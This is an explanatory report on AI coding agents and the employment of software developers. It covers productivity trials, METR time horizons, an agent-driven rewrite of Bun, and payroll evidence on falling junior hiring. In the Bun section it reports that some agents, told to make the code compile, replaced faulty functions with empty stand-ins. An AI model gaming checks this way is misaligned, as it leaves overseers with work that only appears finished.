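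The data can't show whether the price elasticity of demand for software is above or below 1. If prices fell in line with productivity and nothing else raised demand, dividing the growth in output by the growth in productivity would give an elasticity between 1.6 (9.3 ÷ 6.0) and 2.4 (9.3 ÷ 3.9). But people would probably have bought more software every year even at constant prices, as incomes rose and smartphones spread. If that accounted for 5 percentage points of the annual growth, only 4.3 points would be a response to price, and the elasticity would be between 0.7 and 1.1. Whatever the reason, demand has so far grown fast enough to keep employment rising.

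Bessen treats the recent figures as preliminary. He argues that developers' productivity has risen by 150 per cent since 2003 without reducing their numbers, so a further 50 per cent from AI should not reduce them either. That is reasonable if demand keeps growing as it has and the gain arrives at a similar pace. If the gain came in two years instead of ten, rising incomes, new devices and new habits would have much less time to add to demand.

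Consumer apps give one reason for caution. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied four large marketplaces for apps and other programs. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracted hardly any users. These apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Consumers also have limited time to spend on apps.

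Business software may be different, because companies still do much work by hand that software could do, and the study did not cover software written for companies' internal use. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) says that demand could rise more than proportionally, but that productivity gains alone do not determine whether it will.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

The demand model applies only while software needs human labour. Bessen notes that once machines replace people completely, the elasticity of demand no longer matters, because selling more software creates no need for workers. He considered this unlikely in most occupations over the next ten or twenty years. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. He also argued in 2019 that AI failed badly at many of the tasks people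 do at work. That argument is much weaker now that coding agents can often complete whole programming tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for expecting people to stay, which does not depend on AI being bad at coding. In their sandwich model, described in the first section, AI compresses the middle layer, execution, but not deciding or delivering. Execution covers design as well as writing code, and delivery includes testing the software, fitting it into existing systems and maintaining it. They argue that AI has already compressed most of the execution, so making execution instant and perfect would change little.

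They think the other layers will resist automation even as AI improves. Deciding what to build means weighing users' needs, the market and the organisation's priorities. If AI learns to make some of these decisions well, every competitor can use it, so companies will compete on harder decisions that still need people. Delivery needs someone who is accountable for failures, and that person has to understand the system. Societies can also choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, whatever the technology can do. The engineer would become like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

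Some evidence fits this account. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted every generation of AI tool saved 180 per cent more sets of code changes but published only 30 per cent more finished releases. If their working hours stayed the same, labour per release would have fallen by about 23 per cent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3), far less than the volume of code suggests. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and is different from the elasticity of demand for software. With a value that low, extra code is of little use without extra human effort. In the standard formula, if the two start with equal weight, even unlimited code would raise output by only about 26 per cent (0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26).

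The estimate covers the tools developers used up to 2026, and it could rise as tools improve. Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if AI writes code that needs less review or takes over more of the later stages. Their results already suggest that agents, unlike autocomplete, contribute to stages after the code is written, which counts against the claim that AI compresses only the middle layer.

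It is also the main weakness in the comparison with Fortran. Fortran translated formulas that somebody had already worked out. It could not read a user's complaint, find the fault and test the repair. Earlier tools made programmers faster but never did a whole task on their own. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* makes a similar distinction between assistants that complete lines of code and those that complete tickets, the written requests that developers work through. In a survey of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil lists the replacement of whole tasks as one of the main worries of people alarmed about AI and jobs. If agents can do whole tasks, seventy years of growth alongside partial automation is a less useful precedent.

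The strength of this reply depends on what counts as a whole task. An agent can fix a fault from start to finish without deciding whether the clinic should send reminders, or taking responsibility if they go to the wrong patients. But much of a junior engineer's work consists of small, well-specified tasks that an agent can finish. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that the occupation will survive, even if AI takes over most of the work that beginners used to do.

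Their crane comparison also leaves open how many people the occupation will need. A crane needs an operator, but it replaces a gang of labourers. One accountable engineer might supervise the work that ten used to do, and employment would then hold steady only if demand for software grew tenfold. The argument that people must remain in charge explains why the number of engineers won't fall to zero, but how many are employed beyond that minimum depends on how much software people want.

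People who aren't engineers may make some of the extra software. *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* cites a claim by Lovable, whose AI tool builds apps from written descriptions, that 60 per cent of its users are not developers. A marketing manager who builds her own sales dashboard adds to the amount of software, but official statistics still count her as a marketing manager. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such users will replace engineers on important systems, because the users may lack the judgement to check what the AI produces. That doubt seems right for a hospital's patient records, but it is less clearly right for a dashboard that only one person uses.

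A job may also become more valuable just before it disappears. Imas describes a model in which output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so doing one task badly lowers the value of all the work. Suppose an engineer divides her time equally among four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If AI takes over two tasks and does them as well as she did, she can spend twice as long on each of the others. Their quality doubles, and output rises fourfold (2 × 2). Even if AI did its two tasks only half as well, output would be the same as before. In practice, twice the time rarely produces twice the quality, but the model shows how automating part of a job can make the person doing the rest more valuable.

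In reply to Imas, a reader pointed out a less comfortable implication of the same model. A firm gains most from automating the last remaining task, because only then can it stop paying the worker. Workers would therefore become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". If that is right, rising employment and pay for experienced engineers would not show that their jobs were safe, because both could rise until AI could do the last task.

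## How much programming can AI do, and which programmers gain most?

By November 2026, the best publicly available AI models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. This estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. That task length was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

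### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The 27 hours is a 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates one. It pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time for a task, h the horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls off, the curve is

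chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. If h is 27 hours and b is 1 (a value chosen for easy arithmetic), the model succeeds at 90 per cent of three-hour tasks and 80 per cent of tasks that take just under seven hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

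A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may complete some of them every time and others never. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. An employer could safely hand over the tasks it always completes, but would often find it hard to know in advance which those are.

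The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few tasks long enough to test the model. The November study added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

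A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do half the work an engineer does in three days. Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, and the people who set the human completion times knew little about the projects beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. Its horizons are therefore a better guide to how much of a junior engineer's first assignments AI can do than to how well it could replace someone who has maintained the same system for years.

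### Tasks inside companies

AI does less well on the tasks that companies give it. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours at most. Success also varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

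*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that the best-known forecasts badly overstate what AI can do. Naam's figures imply that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, compared with 26.7 hours on an extrapolation of METR's results. The extrapolation exaggerates the gap, because METR measured about 26.7 hours for 50 per cent success, and the time for 80 per cent must be shorter. But when Naam compared estimates for the same models, METR's were still 33 and 41 times as long.

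Neither the 80 per cent threshold nor a shift towards harder tasks seems likely to account for a factor of 33, and METR has itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The threshold is hard to meet on messy work. If more than a fifth of the tasks staff delegate are impossible as described, no agent can meet it at any task length. People may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

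The models are weakest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline" within a year. The poor results give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding what to build will be harder to automate than building it, but the improvement shows that the gap can narrow.

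### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program that runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. It was written in Zig, which makes programmers release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used coding agents to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work used up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at once and cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. At the median US developer's wage, that would have cost over $400,000.

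Sumner wrote almost none of the new code but made the main decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the old structure so that his colleagues would recognise the program. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For each file, one agent wrote the code and two others checked it for faults without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

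For most of the 11 days he watched for trouble and changed the agents' instructions when he found it. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile (get through Rust's checks), some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. Before accepting the new version, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and read much of the code alongside the original.

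The rewrite broke 19 things that the team knows of, all since fixed, and the code went through 11 rounds of security review. In July the new version was still a preview, although Anthropic was already using it in Claude Code, its coding agent. Willison (2026) found the unreleased version's number in a personal copy of Claude Code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the company has an interest in the story.

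Bun also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and its tests, with over a million individual checks, worked whichever language Bun was written in. The clinic has nothing like this for its reminder system, because no test can show whether patients would prefer a text or an email. The speed of the rewrite also helped. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and 11 days leaves little time for that.

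The rewrite apparently took no work away from anyone, since Sumner says the team would never have done it by hand. The project became worthwhile only when its cost fell. The gain went to a very experienced engineer who already knew the code.

### How much of the code does AI write?

Companies often announce what share of their code AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put it at more than a quarter of new code in October 2024 and at 75 per cent in April 2026. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said 20 to 30 per cent in April 2025. At the leading AI companies, AI now writes most of the code.

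None of these figures measures how much work AI saves. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, and now she writes 50 and AI writes another 150. AI writes 75 per cent of the code, but she has saved only half of her writing time. If writing code took up 29 per cent of her week, as in the field study cited earlier, she saves at most 15 per cent of the week, minus the time she spends checking AI's 150 lines. Some of the extra lines may be useful, but others may just do the same thing with more code.

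In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues estimated how much code AI writes and how much it raises developers' output. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions, then applied it to 30 million sets of code changes by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29 per cent of the functions from US developers, but that this raised developers' output, measured in contributions to projects on the site, by only 3.6 per cent. The output figure is probably out of date, because the tools have improved greatly since then, but the gap between the two estimates shows that the share of code written by AI can be a misleading guide to how much it raises output.

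OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It adds that overall progress would probably not speed up as much.

### What the productivity experiments found

For the first well-known trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. A random half could use GitHub Copilot, which then only suggested code as they typed. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56 per cent (confidence interval 21 to 89 per cent). Less experienced programmers seemed to save more, but 95 people are too few to be sure. The task also suited AI, which is much better at building a standard program from scratch than at changing a large existing one.

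*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three field trials of Copilot at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large company. The trials covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, some of whom were randomly chosen to get the tool first. Developers who used it completed 26 per cent more sets of code changes. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. The number of changes is an imperfect measure of output, because developers can split the same work into more pieces. At Microsoft, newer staff increased their output by 27 to 39 per cent and longer-serving staff by 8 to 13 per cent.

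*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, found the opposite. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still thought it had saved them 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). They accepted less than 44 per cent of the code it produced, and reading and rejecting the rest took time. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code very well,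 but the mistaken estimates are a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its February 2026 report, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, suggests that AI saves time. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the ten developers returning from the first trial (with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 4 per cent less among the new recruits (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

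These estimates are hard to interpret because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest, but she submitted only the rest, the trial would show no benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates.

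A newer pilot avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make one program run faster. Those with the newer model matched the others' final result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot cannot show how much time either model saves compared with working by hand.

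### Do beginners or experienced programmers gain more?

The early trials suggest that less experienced programmers gain more, but several later results suggest the reverse. Daniotti and colleagues found that newer GitHub users used AI for about 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for experienced users, yet only the experienced users' output rose detectably. The experienced users also branched out more readily into unfamiliar kinds of software. Sarkar's study of Cursor users, *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), found that more experienced workers accepted more of the code that an agent wrote.

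The studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| Study | Tool | Work | Measure | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Early Copilot | One small new program | Time | Less experienced programmers |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot | Ordinary work at three companies | Sets of changes completed | Newer staff |
| METR's 2025 trial | Mostly Cursor | Tasks in code they knew well | Time | Only experienced developers took part |
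| Daniotti and colleagues | Any, up to 2024 | Python projects on GitHub | Contributions | Longer-standing users |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Ordinary work | Code accepted | More experienced workers |

The results conflict partly because "experienced" means different things in the two studies. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues compared people by how long they had been at the company, so a programmer with 20 years' experience who had just joined would count as new. She would still gain from an assistant that explained unfamiliar code. METR's developers had hardly anything left to learn about their own projects. Both results therefore fit the idea that AI helps people most with code they don't know, whatever their general skill. METR's trial included no beginners, so it can't show that they would have done better.

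The kind of task matters too, because AI saves writing time but somebody has to check the result. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Junior by hand | Junior with AI | Senior by hand | Senior with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small new program with a ready-made test | 4 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Change to a large system | 20 hours | 18 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

On the small program, both engineers can check the code by running the test. Both finish in an hour, which saves the junior 75 per cent of her time and the senior 50 per cent. On the large system, the code may look right and still break something elsewhere. The senior can spot this quickly, but the junior has to study the system first, so she saves only 10 per cent.

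Agents probably shift the gains towards experienced engineers. They write the code for much larger tasks, leaving people to describe the job precisely, notice when the agent has gone wrong and decide whether to accept the result. Sumner did all three for Bun. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence from the early trials. Daniotti and colleagues' data end before agents were common, and neither their study nor Sarkar's comparison of workers by experience was a randomised trial. Beginners may also have used AI to finish sooner rather than to contribute more, which wouldn't show up in a count of contributions, and accepting more code doesn't necessarily save more time.

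### Why a larger gain for beginners need not raise demand for them

Even if juniors gain more, employers may not want more of them. Suppose a senior engineer can either do a task herself or give it to a junior and spend an hour explaining and checking it. The junior costs $50 an hour and the senior $100, as in the previous section. AI then cuts the junior's time on the task by 75 per cent and the senior's by 70 per cent.

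| | Junior does it, senior supervises | Senior does it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 × $50 + 1 × $100 = $500 | 6 × $100 = $600 |
| With AI | 2 × $50 + 1 × $100 = $200 | 1.8 × $100 = $180 |

Before AI, it was cheaper to give the task to the junior. With AI, the junior gained more but still needs an hour of supervision, so it is cheaper for the senior to do the task herself. If AI cut that hour to 15 minutes, giving the task to the junior would cost $125 and be cheaper again. The effect on demand therefore depends on how much time AI saves the people who supervise juniors, which the productivity trials did not measure.

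Some evidence suggests that seniors are keeping such tasks. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea, and concluded that seniors using AI now do work that once went to juniors. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common this is. But Raymond and Dillon, whose study covers thousands of firms, also point out that Copilot reduced junior hiring even though novices had gained most in experiments.

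A junior compares even less favorably with an agent. If the senior needs the same hour to explain the task to an agent and check its work, the cost is $100 plus the price of running the agent, which may be a few dollars for a small task. Even an infinitely fast junior would still require $100 of the senior's time, so making the junior faster could save the firm almost nothing over using the agent. The firm would need some other reason to hire her, such as wanting a senior engineer in five years.

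## Has employment of young software developers fallen, and is AI the reason?

US payroll records up to June 2026 show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since late 2022, while employment of older developers has grown. This suggests that firms are hiring fewer juniors, as we would expect if an AI agent can do small tasks for less than it costs to employ and supervise a junior. AI is probably one of the causes, but the slump in hiring began too early for AI to explain all of it, and nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's share.

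### The payroll study

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed the firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Because the firms stay the same, the totals don't jump when a large company changes its payroll provider. But the sample leaves out every start-up founded since January 2021, and it has too many large firms and manufacturers to represent the whole economy.

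ADP has no job title for about 30 per cent of the workers. Where possible, the researchers filled the gaps with the same person's title from another month. The overall pattern was the same either way, but young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 per cent with the gaps filled and by 8 per cent without.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured AI exposure using scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate the tasks that make up each occupation. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, as 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and otherwise as 0. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four count as 1, four as 0.5 and two as 0, would score 0.6. Brynjolfsson's team ranked the occupations by score and divided them into fifths.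 The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed fifth includes cleaners and plumbers.

These scores are rough. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) compared them with data on what people use Claude for, and the two measures differed about half the time on which occupations were highly exposed. But they matched almost completely for occupations that involve a lot of coding, so developers are probably in the right group. A fixed score can also go out of date. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million US job adverts and found that employers had been rewriting jobs to include fewer of the tasks that AI can do.

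The main result covers all occupations, not just software:

| Workers aged 22 to 25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
| Three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All occupations | −2% |

If employment in the more exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would have risen to 1.10 times its starting level. It fell to 0.89 times that level, and

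0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

so it was 19 per cent below where it would have been. This 19 per cent is the study's headline figure, but it doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these jobs disappeared. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

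The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, updated in July 2026, shows a similar pattern for software developers, with large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall for the youngest group at nearly 20 per cent, citing CNBC's report of a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The article dates the start of the fall to 2024, which may be a mistake. It also gives a 16 per cent decline for young people across all fields exposed to AI, which matches an earlier result from the payroll study, measured from November 2022.

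Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that differences in hiring explain the gap. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and separations fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. So firms have mostly been hiring fewer junior engineers rather than dismissing the ones they had.

### How robust is the result?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say that they are not estimates of AI's effect. They also point out several weaknesses themselves.

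The two groups of occupations were already moving differently before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment grew much faster in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. By mid-2020 the gap between them was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. By November 2022 it was back to about where it had started, and it then fell by about another 17 points. The researchers argue that a return to normal would have stopped in 2022, which seems right. But the boom and its reversal show that these occupations can diverge by more than 10 points for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

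National surveys show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a government survey of households, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The payroll data show a gap of 13 points over the same period. Part of the difference between the sources may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Most of the difference is in education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where many developers work, the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. The disagreement therefore casts more doubt on the figure for the whole economy than on the fall among developers.

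Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Without any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 points relative to the least exposed. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the estimate dropped to 9 points, and the confidence interval just included zero. In the larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the estimate from 19 points to 6.

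This adjustment could be removing a confounder, which is another difference between the groups that affects employment. Exposed occupations employ far more graduates. If the pandemic damaged young people's education, or employers lost interest in new graduates for some other reason unrelated to AI, graduate occupations would have done badly even without AI. Comparing developers with another graduate occupation, such as civil engineers, would then be fairer than comparing them with cleaners, and 9 points would be the better estimate.

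But the adjustment could also be removing part of AI's effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks and lectures, so the occupations that employ many graduates may be nearly the same as those in which AI can do much of the work. If AI has reduced the hiring of young civil engineers as well as young developers, comparing the two subtracts some of that effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth.

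In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and rose in the least exposed. Problems specific to graduates can't explain that difference. But in occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference. Software development is mostly a graduate occupation, so the case for blaming AI is weaker for developers than the headline finding suggests.

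The estimates that compare workers within the same firm have also become less stable. They were the main results in earlier versions of the study, which reported declines of 13 per cent and then 16 per cent. After the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth roughly halved under the original rules for choosing firms, and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up. The new main result is a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for what was happening at each firm. On this measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Because the method changed, 13, 16 and 19 per cent shouldn't be read as a steady rise.

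### Did the fall begin before AI?

The best-known rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the hiring slump began too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone can check the dates on which they base their argument.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
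| March 2022 | The Federal Reserve starts raising interest rates |
| March–April 2022 | Job adverts in the most exposed occupations peak |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI lets companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software |
| June 2023 | Almost half of the fall among young software and customer service workers, as measured in 2025, has already happened |
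| August 2023 | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT for large companies |

For ChatGPT to have caused the fall, firms would have had to test it, reorganise their work around it and cut junior hiring within about six months. Iscenko and Curto Millet think this is implausible, especially as in late 2023 fewer than 10 per cent of large US businesses were even planning to use AI to produce goods or services. Programmers had GitHub Copilot before ChatGPT, but it was so limited that few managers would have stopped hiring juniors because of it.

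They also explain how a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to young workers. Imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds join, so the group shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. If hiring fell most in the exposed occupations, the number of young workers would also fall most there, even if employers weren't avoiding juniors in particular.

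Job adverts seemed to support this. Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million US adverts from September 2019 to August 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, adverts for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and junior adverts levelled off sooner. If firms were replacing juniors with AI, junior adverts should have fallen further than senior ones.

In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how strongly their employment had reacted to past interest-rate changes. The occupations most exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on interest rates but is hardly exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the 18-point estimate unchanged. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods, so it may miss how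 expensive borrowing affected software companies that relied on investors' money.

They also reply that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ageing effect can continue for years. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 each year and nobody leaves, so it has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. In 2022 hiring drops to 80 a year and stays there. The group shrinks to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320 in 2026. The single cut in hiring causes four years of decline, and then the group stops shrinking. If the gap keeps widening well beyond 2026, a one-off cut in 2022 can't be the whole explanation.

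For interest rates to explain the decline up to 2026, though, hiring would have had to stay low even after rates came down. In the payroll data, the difference in hiring between young workers more and less exposed to AI appeared only after 2022. The same gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't need a degree. People enter those jobs younger, so the ageing effect shouldn't distort the 22-to-25 group in the same way.

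The two sides are now closer on timing. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that, after adjusting for what was happening at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They conclude that factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. By 2024 AI tools were better and more companies had them, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

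### Are there too many graduates?

US universities awarded more than twice as many computing degrees in 2023 as ten years earlier. The increase makes it harder for each graduate to find a job, but it doesn't explain why fewer young developers have one. If the number of applicants rises and employers' needs stay the same, firms can fill their posts more easily and perhaps more cheaply, so employment should stay level or rise.

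A glut should also hold down pay. In the payroll data, the base pay of developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT came out, though the difference later narrowed. This is weak evidence against a glut. If firms stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors first, average junior pay would rise even if nobody got a better offer. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

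The number of graduates matters much more for unemployment. Suppose the number of graduates seeking junior posts rises from 110 to 130, while the number of posts falls from 100 to 90. The number of graduates without a post then rises from 10 to 40. Of the extra 30, 20 are due to the increase in graduates and 10 to the loss of posts. Graduates would find it much harder to get a job, although employers had cut junior posts by only a tenth.

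General unemployment figures can't separate these causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put unemployment among recent graduates aged 22 to 27 at 4.8 per cent, higher than the 4.0 per cent for all workers but lower than the 7.4 per cent for all young people of that age. The graduate figure covers every subject, and unemployment among the young usually rises more than average when hiring slows.

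Students can't respond quickly to a change in the job market because a degree usually takes four years. Someone who chose computing during the 2021 hiring boom graduated in 2025, when there were far fewer openings. Enrolment in computing courses at US universities began to fall in 2025, but the students who started that year won't graduate until 2029. Graduates will therefore probably face strong competition for several more years, even if firms stop cutting junior posts.

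### The technology slump, tax and offshoring

The end of the pandemic hiring boom is another possible cause. According to CIO Dive, Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, attributed part of the weakness in technology hiring in late 2025 to earlier overstaffing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether a technology slump explained the pattern among young workers. Leaving out all computer occupations barely changed their estimate (from 19.3 points to 19.0), and leaving out technology firms reduced it to 16.6. A technology slump therefore can't be the whole explanation for the wider pattern. But a test that leaves out developers can't show why their own employment fell. AI may have reduced employment among young customer service workers, for example, while young developers' employment fell mainly because a boom ended.

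Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, provide a more direct test. They used a national household survey to track all occupations that involve a lot of coding, including network administrators and web developers. They then estimated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same share of coders as it grew or shrank. For example, if the software industry grew by 2 per cent but its number of coders didn't change, the 2-point gap would be due to something that affected coders in particular.

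Before ChatGPT's release, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 per cent a year. Afterwards, growth slowed by 3.9 percentage points, to about 1 per cent. Conditions in the industries that employ coders explain only about a quarter of the slowdown, leaving roughly 3 points unexplained. This is good evidence that something hurt coders' employment more than that of other workers in the same industries, but it doesn't show that the cause was AI. The study behind these figures also doesn't separate junior coders from senior ones.

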